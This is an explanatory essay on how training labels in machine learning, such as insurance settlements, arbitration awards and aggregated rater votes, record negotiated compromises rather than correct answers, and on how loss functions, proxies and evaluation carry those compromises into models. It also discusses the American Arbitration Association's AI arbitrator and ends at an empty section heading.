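# When training labels record negotiated compromises rather than correct answers

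## What a compromise label is

A compromise label is an answer in a dataset that people who disagreed reached by bargaining, by arbitration, by pooling their judgments or by applying an institution's rules. A machine-learning model trained on the dataset treats that answer as correct. Insurance files contain many such labels. One personal injury claim, from an accident in Australia in December 1994, was reported to the insurer in January 1995 and closed the same month for $2,915.43, with no lawyer involved. The file records injuries, dates and legal representation, but not what the claimant first asked, what the insurer first offered or what a court would have awarded. Perhaps the claimant thought the injury was worth $5,000, the insurer thought it was worth $1,500, and both preferred a figure in between to a longer argument. A model can learn to predict that figure, but it may not match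 what either side thought the injury was worth or what a court would have awarded.

The claim is one of 22,036 in a dataset that accompanies a 2008 statistics textbook by de Jong and Heller. Hong (2025), in *Conformal prediction of future insurance claims in the regression problem*, used the data to test a method for predicting the settled amount of the next claim. Settled amounts in the dataset have a median of 13,845 and a mean of 38,367, and 64 percent of the claims involved a lawyer. Hong applied the method to European insurance rules, which require an insurer to hold enough capital to cover its losses with a probability of 99.5 percent. At that level, the method gave an upper limit of 544,093. The settled amount is the right number for this purpose because the insurer has to pay it whatever the injury was worth. A judge who wanted to know the fair compensation for a broken wrist would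 need a different number, which the dataset does not contain.

### Labels, targets and ground truth

Hong's problem is one of supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from labelled examples. Each example pairs inputs (here the injury codes, the dates and whether a lawyer was present) with an answer, called the label. Typically, the model predicts an answer, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the label, without checking whether the label is right, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the next prediction is closer. After many rounds, the model can produce answers for cases that nobody has labelled.

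Hong writes the general setup as Y = g(X) + ε, where Y is the label, X is the inputs, g is the unknown rule that connects them, and ε is random error. When Y is a settlement, g describes how settlements depend on the inputs. If claimants with lawyers get more money for the same injury, that difference is part of g, which the model should learn, rather than part of ε. A model that learns the effect of lawyers on payouts is therefore working as intended.

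The target is the quantity the model's user wants to know. The label is the target for an insurer setting aside capital, but not for the judge, so predicting the label more accurately may bring the judge no closer to the target.

Machine-learning researchers often call their labels "ground truth". The term has been used since the 1960s in remote sensing, where one definition restricts it to information obtained by direct measurement at ground level rather than by interpreting an image taken from far away. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) recounts how the meaning has since loosened, so that in machine learning it now covers whatever information the developers assume to be true. A negotiated compromise is not a direct measurement, so it can be ground truth only in this newer sense.

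### Four ways in which a compromise label arises

In bargaining, the parties themselves agree on the answer, as in the injury claim and in medical malpractice payments. The United States government records malpractice payments in the National Practitioner Data Bank. *Medical Malpractice Payment Reporting (MMPR)* (2025), the Data Bank's guidance for the insurers and other bodies that file reports, warns that a report means only that someone made a payment, not that malpractice occurred. *Rule 408. Compromise Offers and Negotiations*, part of the Federal Rules of Evidence, bars the parties from using a compromise to prove that a disputed claim was valid or how much it was worth. The rule is also meant to encourage settlement, so it does not rest only on doubts about how informative settlements are. Still, training a model to treat settlements as the value of claims relies on the same inference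 that the rule bars in court.

Arbitration hands the decision to an outsider whom both sides have agreed to obey. Say a union asks for a pay rise of 6 percent, the employer offers 2, and the arbitrator awards 4. The award binds both sides and goes into the record as the outcome, although neither side argued for it. (How offers and outside options shape such figures is a subject in its own right.)

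A label can also come from combining the separate judgments of several raters on the same item, using an aggregation rule such as majority vote or the mean. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) describes comments that raters scored from 0 (not offensive) to 2 (offensive), including a case of political satire on which they disagreed. If three of five raters give such a comment a 0 and two give it a 2, the majority vote is 0 and the mean is 0.8, a score no rater gave. Similar disagreements occur in the comparisons used to build reward models, which guide the training of language models.

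Finally, an institution's rule may determine what goes into the record. In an example from the National Practitioner Data Bank, a doctor's insurer and a patient sign a "high-low agreement" before trial, which says the patient will receive between $50,000 and $200,000 whatever the jury decides. The jury finds the doctor liable and awards $40,000. The insurer pays the agreed minimum of $50,000, but must report a payment of $40,000 and explain the other $10,000 in a written note. A model that reads only the payment column would learn from the $40,000 figure, although the patient received $50,000. The example also shows that one record can have several origins, in this case a bargain, a verdict and a filing rule.

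### Noise, selection and indeterminacy

Three other problems with labels are easy to mistake for compromise. The most familiar is label noise, meaning error around a correct answer. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines noise as a mismatch between the label that a rater reports and the judgment that the rater actually holds, and lists fatigue, inattention and ambiguous instructions among its causes. The test for noise is whether more care or more raters would converge on one answer. Ten people who measure a table will get slightly different lengths. With more time and a better tape their readings draw together, and the average of many readings comes close to the length of the table. (They could all be using the same misprinted tape, so convergence does not prove that the answer is correct.)

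The test must check whether individual answers converge, because an average stabilizes as raters are added even when they disagree. If half of all readers find a piece of satire harmless and half find it offensive, a thousand raters will produce a very stable mean of about 1, a view that hardly anybody holds. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, ran a similar test on judgments about whether one statement follows from another. They collected more ratings and varied how much context the raters saw, and the disagreements very often persisted. Many datasets have too few ratings per item for such a check. According to *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, the usual statistics for detecting a two-way split become unreliable with around five raters per item.

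A dataset can contain both errors and meaningful disagreement. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticises earlier work for overlooking that the two occur in the same labels, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a diagnostic for whether a labelling task behaves as if all raters shared a single truth. Settlements probably also mix the two. A second medical examination might correct a mistaken diagnosis and bring the two sides closer together, but it would not remove a difference that exists because only one side could afford to wait.

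Selection effects concern which cases have a recorded outcome, and they can distort a dataset even when every label is accurate. *Quantifying Social Inflation in Liability Insurance with Advanced Statistical Methods* (Fung, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analysed 74,188 American verdicts and settlements from 2009 to 2024. The number of cases in the database fell over the period, especially after 2020, while the remaining cases became more severe and complex. An index of the total amounts payable to plaintiffs, adjusted for general inflation and set at 100 for 2009, reached 1,012 by 2024 with no correction for the changing mix of cases, but only 317 after correction for case characteristics. Much of the apparent tenfold rise came from a change in which cases entered the database. The injury data Hong used have a simpler gap of this kind, since they leave out every claim that closed without a payment.

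Under label indeterminacy, the true label of a case cannot be known, and every way of filling it in rests on an untestable assumption. For example, Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, trained models on 90,732 Pennsylvania cases to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. Only 0.01 percent of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, typically because of an event such as escape or death. The rest are accurately labeled "appeared", but they appeared because they were in jail, and nobody can know whether they would have come to court if released.

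The consequences can be serious and hard to see. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) studied 2,676 patients who had been resuscitated after cardiac arrest. Doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment from 1,650 of them, who then died, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered. The paper compared ten ways of handling the missing answers. One assumed that every withdrawal was correct, another ignored these patients, and several used estimates from a panel of experts. The ten resulting models were almost equally accurate on patients with known outcomes, scoring between 0.921 and 0.927 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they disagreed about the patients with unknowable outcomes. Doctors often withdraw treatment when the chance of recovery is 1 percent or less, and for 323 of these patients, about one in five, at least one model put the chance in that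 range while another put it above 10 percent.

A settled lawsuit can raise all of these difficulties, which may be why people confuse them. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, point out that leaving settled cases out of a dataset introduces a selection effect, because cases do not settle at random. Keeping them in introduces indeterminacy, because no one can say what the court would have decided. Both difficulties depend on the target. The label is indeterminate if the target is the court's decision, but known exactly if the target is the settlement. It is a compromise label in either case, because that term describes how the answer came about.

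### Is every label a construction?

One might object that compromise labels aren't special, since people make all labels. Högberg and colleagues argue in a position paper that every ground truth is a human construction. Someone has to decide which sources of knowledge count, how to interpret the observations, which values to record and who may validate them, and different decisions would have produced a different dataset for the same task. They apply this argument to direct measurements and expert judgments as well as to crowd votes and synthetic data.

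Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of craters on Mars in which a crater counted as "fresh" only if the archive held an image of the same spot from before the impact. In another of their examples, a model that sorted the Martian surface into 14 types of terrain reached 74 percent accuracy, and after the investigators merged the types into 5, a new model reached 92 percent. Which scheme is right depends on what the map is for. A widely used mushroom dataset has only two classes, edible and poisonous, because its makers put species of "unknown edibility" in the poisonous class. They kept no record of which species these were. Högberg and colleagues recommend that researchers document such choices, build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results. They argue that more data might improve a model's performance, but the larger dataset would still depend on choices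 of this kind.

This seems right, but the examples suggest that some labels are more checkable than others. The authors remark that some "genuinely fresh" craters probably received the label "not fresh". That remark makes sense only if there is a fact about when those craters formed and the labels are wrong about it. Similarly, people chose the mushroom categories and the rule for filing mushrooms of unknown edibility, but each of those mushrooms is either poisonous or not, and a toxicologist could in principle find out which.

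Medical images show how far such checking can go. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes 10,015 images of pigmented skin lesions, with diagnoses based on four kinds of evidence. For more than half of the lesions, a pathologist had examined the removed tissue. The other diagnoses rested on microscopy of the living skin, on follow-up visits at which a mole had not changed, or on two experts who had independently given the same benign diagnosis. All four kinds of evidence involve human judgment, even the biopsies, and the dataset excludes cases in which the pathologist's report was ambiguous. But some of the evidence is stronger than the rest, and anyone who doubted the two experts could ask for a biopsy. Someone who doubts a measured length can similarly measure it again with a better instrument.

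Only part of the injury claim that closed at $2,915.43 can be checked against evidence. An X-ray can confirm a fracture and payslips can confirm lost wages, but nothing can measure how much money pain is worth. A court might have chosen a different figure, but that would have been another institution's answer, reached under its own rules. Some philosophers of law would still say that a correct figure exists. Ronald Dworkin, whom Steging and Zbiegień discuss, argued that even hard legal cases have a right answer in principle, which proper interpretation can discover. Even if Dworkin is correct, a settlement is weak evidence of the right answer, because the people who signed it only had to agree on a figure, not find the correct one.

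## How bargaining and arbitration turn a dispute into a number

### The settlement range

A plaintiff who receives a settlement offer has to compare it with what a trial would probably bring. Landes (1971), in *An Economic Analysis of the Courts*, modelled the choice between a plea bargain and a criminal trial in this way, and other economists soon applied the idea to civil suits. Suppose both sides agree that the plaintiff has a probability p of winning and would then be awarded damages J. A trial costs the plaintiff c_p and the defendant c_d, and each side pays its own costs, as is usual in the United States. On average, a trial leaves the plaintiff with pJ − c_p, so the plaintiff should refuse any lower offer. The defendant loses pJ + c_d on average and should refuse to pay more than that. Both sides prefer any amount between these two figures, known as the settlement range, to a trial.

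Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and has a 60 percent chance of winning at a trial that would cost the plaintiff $20,000 and the defendant $10,000. The expected award is $60,000, so the plaintiff's minimum settlement is $60,000 − $20,000 = $40,000, and the defendant's maximum is $60,000 + $10,000 = $70,000. The $30,000 between these figures is the sum of the two trial costs, which the parties save by settling and divide between them.

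The range also depends on who pays the costs. If the loser had to pay both sides' costs, the range for the same claim would run from $48,000 to $78,000. The range can also disappear when the two sides disagree about the odds. If the plaintiff thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning and the defendant thinks that chance is 40 percent, the plaintiff wants at least $60,000 and the defendant will pay at most $50,000. Such cases tend to go to trial, which is one reason tried cases are an unusual sample.

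### Where in the range the parties settle

The range still allows many settlements. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) set four conditions for a rule that would pick a single one. No other possible agreement should be better for both parties. Two parties in identical positions should get the same. The result should not depend on the units used to measure each party's satisfaction, and it should not change if options the rule did not choose are removed. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. If both sides care only about the expected amount of money, this rule splits the savings equally, and the example claim settles at $55,000.

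Even this equal split differs from the average court award of $60,000, because the plaintiff had more to lose from a trial. A label can therefore reflect the cost of going to court even when neither side is the stronger bargainer.

Later economists, including Kalai (1977) in *Nonsymmetric Nash Solutions and Replications of 2-Person Bargaining Problems*, dropped the condition that identical parties get the same. The rule then needs a bargaining weight w, the plaintiff's share of the gains from settling. For a settlement S, the parties maximise

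(S − (pJ − c_p))^w × ((pJ + c_d) − S)^(1 − w).

At the maximum, the plaintiff's gain and the defendant's gain stand in the ratio w to 1 − w. Solving for S gives

S = (1 − w)(pJ − c_p) + w(pJ + c_d).

The settlement equals the plaintiff's minimum when the weight w is 0 and the defendant's maximum when w is 1. In the example, w = 0.5 gives $55,000 again, while w = 0.2 gives 0.8 × 40,000 + 0.2 × 70,000 = $46,000.

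Now consider a weaker claim between evenly matched parties. With p = 0.51 and everything else the same, the range runs from $31,000 to $61,000. An equal split gives $46,000. The file records the same number for a fairly strong claim by a weak bargainer and for a coin-toss claim by an equal one. Many other combinations fit too:

| Chance of winning (p) | Plaintiff's weight (w) | Settlement range | Settlement |
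|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0 | $46,000 to $76,000 | $46,000 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | $40,000 to $70,000 | $46,000 |
| 0.51 | 0.5 | $31,000 to $61,000 | $46,000 |
| 0.36 | 1 | $16,000 to $46,000 | $46,000 |

So the label alone cannot separate merit from power, although it carries some information about merit. Anyone who knows J and the trial costs can infer that the chance of winning lay between 36 and 66 percent. This range widens as the costs grow relative to the claim. If the same parties, with the same costs, settled a $30,000 claim for $10,000, the formula would fit any chance of winning from 0 to 100 percent. The practical range is somewhat narrower, because a plaintiff with almost no chance of winning could hardly make a believable threat to go to trial. For small claims, then, a settlement may provide very little information about who was right.

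### What moves the bargaining weight

Nash's rule takes w as given, and one explanation for its value is patience. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two parties who take turns making offers and both lose by waiting. As the time between offers shrinks, the plaintiff's share approaches r_d / (r_p + r_d), where r_p and r_d are the rates at which the plaintiff and the defendant discount future money. A plaintiff who has to borrow at 40 percent a year while waiting, against an insurer whose money costs 10 percent, would have a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, which is the weight that gives the $46,000 settlement. The model fits lawsuits imperfectly because its parties can't go to court, but it shows how a need for cash can lower a settlement for the same injury.

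Wealth also affects how much risk a person can bear. In the example, a trial gives the plaintiff a 60 percent chance of netting $80,000 and a 40 percent chance of losing $20,000. Someone who could not afford the loss might accept less than $40,000 to avoid the gamble, which lowers the bottom of the range. Caution can also reduce the plaintiff's share of the gain from settling. If the plaintiff's satisfaction grows with the square root of the amount gained, and the defendant's grows in direct proportion to it, Nash's original rule gives the plaintiff a third of the $30,000 instead of half.

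A lawyer can change almost every term in the formula. A good one may raise the chance of winning, the damages and the share of the gains. The fee arrangement can matter as much as the lawyer's skill. Suppose a lawyer takes the example case for a third of whatever the client recovers, and also bears the $20,000 cost of a trial. The client now pays nothing toward a trial and should refuse any offer below $60,000. The lawyer expects a fee of $20,000 from a trial, which would only cover the costs, and so would do better with almost any settlement. The figure they accept may depend on which of them decides.

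Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, added an advantage that comes from being in court often. He distinguished "repeat players", such as insurers, finance companies and prosecutors, from "one-shotters", such as accident victims and divorcing spouses. Repeat players know how similar cases have ended, have specialists at hand, and deal regularly with the officials involved. They can also accept losing some cases if their policy benefits them over hundreds. An insurer might refuse to pay $55,000 on a claim worth that much, because a reputation for stubbornness will lower what later claimants ask for. A claimant with one injury has no later cases in which stubbornness could help. Galanter also argued that repeat players tend to settle cases that might produce an unfavourable precedent and fight those that might produce a good one. Over time, this would shift the rules in their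 favour and improve their value of p.

### Do arbitrators split the difference?

In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may award any amount. In the earlier pay dispute, the union asked for 6 percent, the employer offered 2, and the arbitrator seems to have simply split the difference at 4. If arbitrators did decide this way, each side would gain by taking an extreme position, and neither would want to make concessions beforehand. Stevens (1966), in *Is Compulsory Arbitration Compatible with Bargaining?*, proposed a remedy that became known as final-offer arbitration. Each side submits one last offer, and the arbitrator must pick one of the two. An extreme offer is then risky, because the arbitrator may choose the other one. Major League Baseball settles salary disputes this way.

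Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, assumed that the arbitrator has a private view of the right award and picks whichever offer is closer to it. The parties can only guess at that view, so each side weighs the larger gain from a bolder offer against its lower chance of winning. Brams and Merrill (1983) showed in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* that if the parties' guesses follow a bell curve and neither side minds risk, the offers sit on either side of the middle, about 2.5 standard deviations apart. For example, if both sides expect the arbitrator to favour about 4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the union should ask for 5 and the employer should offer 3. An arbitrator who privately favours 4.1 percent must then award 5. A model trained on such awards would learn from figures that the arbitrators may have thought too high or too low.

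Farber (1981), in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration*, pointed out that the same reasoning makes conventional awards hard to interpret. If the parties place their offers around the award they expect, the award will fall near the midpoint even when the arbitrator ignores the offers. Awards near the midpoint therefore don't prove that arbitrators split the difference.

In *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, Ashenfelter and Bloom (1984) studied police pay disputes in New Jersey, where the law required final-offer arbitration unless both sides chose the conventional kind. Unions won about two-thirds of the final-offer cases, but one set of standards could explain the arbitrators' decisions under both systems. The unions seem to have won more often because they made more cautious offers, not because arbitrators favoured them. A model trained only on who won would probably confuse a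 cautious offer with a strong union case.

Farber and Bazerman (1986), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, varied the facts and the offers independently to separate their effects on awards. They gave practising arbitrators 25 invented pay disputes, each with two offers and facts such as the inflation rate and the employer's financial health. They modelled a conventional award as a weighted average of the midpoint between the offers and an "appropriate" award that depends only on the facts. The results supported this model, and the arbitrators gave the offers less weight the further apart they were. As an example with invented weights, suppose the appropriate award is 5 percent and the offers are 2 and 6. An arbitrator who gives the midpoint a weight of 0.25 awards 4.75. If the union had asked for 10, the midpoint would have been 6, but the arbitrator might have given it a weight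 of only 0.1 and awarded 5.1. Asking for four more points would have gained the union about a third of a point.

The evidence is mixed, and how much an award reflects compromise probably depends on the kind of dispute. Bloom (1986), in *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior under Conventional Arbitration*, found that awards tended to split the difference, with almost no sign that the facts had any further systematic effect. Bloom warned that much of the variation remained unexplained, so the finding describes the system as a whole better than it describes any single arbitrator. Keer and Naimark (2001), in *Arbitrators Do Not "Split the Baby"*, examined 54 international business cases at the American Arbitration Association and found that the claimant got either everything or nothing in roughly two-thirds of them. Naimark worked for the Association, which has an interest in this result.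 Still, a question like whether a contractor breached a contract plausibly leaves less room for compromise than the size of a pay rise.

### Repeat players before an arbitrator

Arbitrators usually need the parties to choose them, so they have reason to care how their awards look. *Arbitrator Behavior* (Ashenfelter, 1987) argued that this should make arbitrators interchangeable, because if either side can reject a candidate, anyone who predictably leans one way will lose work. The argument depends on both sides knowing the arbitrators' records, which a union and a large employer might but a single customer typically doesn't. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2018) studied about 9,000 disputes between investors and brokerage firms and found that industry-friendly arbitrators were about 40 percent more likely to be selected than consumer-friendly ones. Competition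 for work there seems to reward arbitrators who lean towards the better-informed side.

Employment cases show a similar pattern. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) examined 1,213 awards made through the American Arbitration Association between 2003 and 2007 under employer-written procedures. Employees won 21.4 percent of the cases. They won less often and received less money when the employer had appeared in several cases, and did worse still when the employer had appeared before the same arbitrator more than once. *The Arbitration Epidemic* (Stone and Colvin, 2015) reported that employees won 17.9 percent of cases when the employer was new to the arbitrator, but only 4.5 percent after the employer had brought 25 cases to that arbitrator.

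These figures do not show that the arbitrators were biased. Large employers may have better personnel departments, or may settle the claims they expect to lose, leaving weaker claims for arbitration. A model trained on the awards would learn the pattern whatever its cause.

The Association's reply is mainly about access. In The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, Bridget McCormack, then its chief executive, argued that people are far more likely to get a hearing and an award in arbitration than in court, where judges dismiss many employees' claims early. McCormack added that the Association requires businesses to file their arbitration clauses with it and meet its due process standards. The point about early dismissals is fair. Employees who reach trial have stronger cases than average, so comparing their success rate with Colvin's 21.4 percent makes the courts look better for employees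 than they are. But this does not explain why employees do worse in arbitration against employers who return to it repeatedly. More people may get a decision in arbitration even if the decisions favour repeat players.

### An arbitrator trained on awards

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator trained on the Association's own awards. The Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes a system limited to construction disputes between two parties that need no live witnesses. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports a limit of $25,000 per claim and lists disputes between health insurers and hospitals or doctors as the next planned area.

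According to LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025), the developers trained the AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards (about 1,400 cases, according to Law360, 2025). They chose construction partly because those awards usually give reasons, so the system could learn how arbitrators get from the evidence to a conclusion. Experts also labelled examples to refine it.

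Each award records what an arbitrator or panel decided and why. Unlike a settlement figure, it shows which contract clause or delivery date mattered, but it is still not a verified answer. Courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, as the law professor David Horton explained in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), so an award with a mistake in it will normally stand. Disputes settled before a decision produce no such record. Hahn Loeser's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* asks which cases went into the training set and who won them. If large contractors won more often than small subcontractors, for good reasons or bad, the system may have learned that pattern.

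Whether this is a fault depends on what the system is meant to do. Svetlana Gitman of the Association told Mayer Brown (2025) that it "is designed to replicate a human judgment". Writing in *Practical Exposure to AI*, Diana Didia (2026), the Association's chief technology officer, names "human parity" as the benchmark and rejects "theoretical perfection". Past awards are the right labels for that aim, but not for telling a subcontractor what the contract requires.

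The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a process in which a human arbitrator signs every award. The parties upload their arguments and evidence, the system summarises them, and each side can correct the summaries. The system then analyses the key issues, the arbitrator comments on the analysis, and the system drafts an award, which the arbitrator may revise before issuing it. The parties can catch a misread invoice in the summaries, but they never see the analysis or the draft, so they cannot tell how far the arbitrator departed from the system's proposed result.

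Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators will defer to the draft, because people who review a machine's recommendations tend to accept them even when they contain errors. LawNext reports that arbitrators in the tests told the Association they got through the case materials 30 to 50 percent faster than usual. Either better organised files or less scrutiny could explain the speed. Deference could also affect later versions, because the arbitrators' edits feed back into the system. If an arbitrator leaves a doubtful draft unedited, that may count as approval, and the system would then learn partly from its own output.

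There is little public evidence on how well the system works. Before the launch, the Association tested it in more than 1,000 simulated cases based on completed disputes, with arbitrators, lawyers and law students playing the roles. It reports that cases finish 20 to 25 percent faster and cost at least 35 percent less. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the system had taken any real cases, so they cannot have come from live disputes. The Association has also projected that cases will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 percent. None of these numbers measures whether the awards are right, or how often the draft matches what an arbitrator would have decided alone.

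Both parties must agree to use the system, and few have. McCormack told The Verge in February 2026 that one case had come in. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced an award by March. McCormack also said that the law professor John Choi had tested the system against a human baseline, and that the results were "excellent" but not yet public. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* (June 2026) explains the human role again but gives no performance figures.

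A small experiment on other systems suggests that such figures should show which side gains when decisions change. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, three people from the online dispute service Kleros describe giving language models 99 disputes between a cryptocurrency exchange and its customers. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human jurors' results. The next version, Opus 4.8, agreed with Opus 4.7 in 88 cases (89 percent), but 10 of the 11 changed decisions went from the customer to the company. The authors warn that a company could name the model most favourable to it in its contracts, much as parties that arbitrate often now choose among arbitrators. They have a commercial interest in the comparison because Kleros sells decisions by human jurors, but they have published the data,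 so the counts are easy to check.

The Association also sells a version of its system, the Resolution Simulator, for use before arbitration begins. It takes one side's submissions and produces a non-binding decision, which the National Law Review says lawyers can use to prepare for settlement talks. A party that trusts the result will use it as an estimate of pJ and set its bargaining limit accordingly. Past awards could then influence settlements in disputes that never reach an arbitrator.

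## What a model recovers from compromise labels

### How the loss function chooses the answer

A loss function turns the gap between a prediction and its label into a penalty, and training makes the average penalty as small as possible. Suppose three claims with identical inputs settled at $10,000, $20,000 and $90,000. The model has to give all three the same prediction, so it cannot match every label. Squared error, which penalises the square of the gap, is smallest at the mean, $40,000. Absolute error, which penalises the gap itself, is smallest at the median, $20,000. (Raising the prediction by a dollar from there would bring it closer to one label and further from two.)

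The choice of loss function matters for settlements because a few very large ones pull the mean upwards. In the injury data Hong used, the mean is nearly three times the median, and a model with no inputs would predict one or the other depending on the loss function. An insurer budgeting for total payouts needs the mean, while a claimant who wants to know what a typical claim brings needs the median.

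The choice of loss function also affects which model looks best in evaluation. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset price and three forecasters. The "statistician" knew how the simulation worked and forecast the true mean each day, the "optimist" always forecast 5, and the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lowest squared error, but the pessimist narrowly won on absolute error, and the optimist won on relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the forecast. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a forecast should name either the loss function or the quantity they want.

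When the labels are categories, the usual loss function is cross-entropy, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. Suppose six of ten raters answer "no" when asked whether a comment is offensive. If q is the model's probability of "no", training on all ten labels gives an average penalty of −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is smallest when q is 0.6. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) gives the general rule that the average correction depends on the predicted probability of a category minus the share of labels in that category. Training therefore raises a prediction of 50 percent, which is 10 points too low, and the average correction is zero at 60 percent.

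If the dataset keeps only the majority label, the share of "no" becomes 100 percent, and training pushes the prediction towards certainty. Similar comments with a "yes" majority may limit this, but the label doesn't record that four people disagreed. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) found in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that training on the full split instead brought predictions an average of 32 percent closer to that split on three datasets. Even then, the 60 percent only estimates how likely a rater is to say "no", not how likely the comment is to be harmless.

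### Two groups with identical claims

The same reasoning applies to bargained sums. In the earlier example, the same claim settled at $55,000 between equal bargainers and at $46,000 when the plaintiff's bargaining weight was 0.2. Suppose an insurer's files contain thousands of claims like it, and that having a lawyer changes only the claimant's bargaining weight. Half the claimants have lawyers and settle at $55,000, and the other half have none and settle at $46,000.

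If the inputs to a model trained with squared error include whether the claimant has a lawyer, the model will predict $55,000 for claimants with lawyers and $46,000 for the others. If it has no information that distinguishes the groups, it will predict the average, $50,500, for everyone.

Suppose the insurer deletes the column on legal representation but keeps the postcode. Two postcodes have equal numbers of claimants, and 80 percent of those in the north have lawyers, compared with 20 percent in the south. The model will predict 0.8 × 55,000 + 0.2 × 46,000 = $53,200 in the north and $47,800 in the south. Postcode is now a proxy variable, an input that stands in for one the model was not given. A northern claimant without a lawyer gets a higher prediction because most of the neighbours have one, and a southern claimant with a lawyer gets a lower prediction because most of the neighbours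 don't. Training on absolute error would widen the gap between the postcodes, because the model would predict the median settlement, which is $55,000 in the north and $46,000 in the south.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested how proxies carry a bias from labels into predictions. In seven datasets, the researchers changed positive labels in a disadvantaged group to negative, for example by recording high-earning women as low earners. They trained models without group membership as an input and tested them on unaltered labels. Models trained on the original income labels correctly identified high earners 8 percentage points more often among men than among women. Changing a fifth of the high-earning women's labels widened the gap to 21 points, and changing all of them widened it to 55.

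In a dataset on employment, by contrast, changing every positive label in the disadvantaged ethnic group widened the gap only from 5 points to 9, probably because the other inputs revealed less about ethnicity than those in the income data revealed about gender. A model that predicted group membership from those inputs scored 0.68 for ethnicity and 0.93 for gender, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The employment models also missed more employed people in the advantaged group, much as the $50,500 prediction spreads one group's low settlements across everyone. Weak proxies therefore narrowed the gap between the groups without removing the error.

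### Why more data and better test scores do not help

More data reduces random error. If individual settlements scatter around $46,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, the average of 100 settlements will typically be within about $1,000 of that figure, and the average of 10,000 will be within about $100. The $9,000 difference between the groups is a difference between two averages, so more data makes the model's estimate of it more precise but does not remove it.

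Collecting more cases from the disadvantaged group may even do harm. Ceccon and colleagues changed a fifth of that group's positive labels, then compared models trained with and without the group. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons. This is weak evidence, because in five of those six the improvement was smaller than its standard deviation. But it suggests that representing a group better in the data helps little if its labels are wrong.

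More inputs can also make a model worse, and an ordinary test will not show it. Developers usually test a model on cases they held back from training, but here those cases are also settlements, reached through the same bargaining between the same kinds of people. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of the three models from the example in predicting settlements and in predicting the $60,000 that a court would award on average.

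| Input | Predictions | Error on settlements | Error on the average court award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | $55,000 and $46,000 | $0 | $10,512 |
| Postcode only | $53,200 and $47,800 | $3,600 | $9,876 |
| Neither | $50,500 | $4,500 | $9,500 |

The model with the perfect test score is the worst of the three at predicting what a court would award, so a developer who wanted to predict awards and chose by test score would choose the wrong model. The other two are also poor predictors, since all three predict less than $60,000.

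*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that a model trained on recorded labels will generally predict the true outcome better without an input if, among cases alike in every other input, that input has opposite correlations with the label and the true outcome. The proof assumes that predictions change linearly with the input. The paper's main example is policing. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from a heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood therefore improves predictions of arrest but can worsen predictions of crime.

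Settlements could work the same way. Suppose wealthy claimants see more doctors for the same injury and also bargain harder. Of two claimants with equal medical bills, the wealthier one is probably less badly hurt but may still settle for more.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also had health data that recorded both spending and illness. They trained two models to predict a patient's future medical costs, one with 150 inputs and one with only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, however many places the care programme had. It also selected more Black patients, who tend to incur lower costs than equally sick white patients.

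Imperfect labels alone do not justify dropping inputs. The paper shows that extra inputs generally help when the labels differ from the truth only by independent noise. They could also help with settlements if lawyers turn down weak claims, because having a lawyer would then be a sign of merit. But a developer who has only settlements cannot check whether lawyers do this.

### What would separate merit from power

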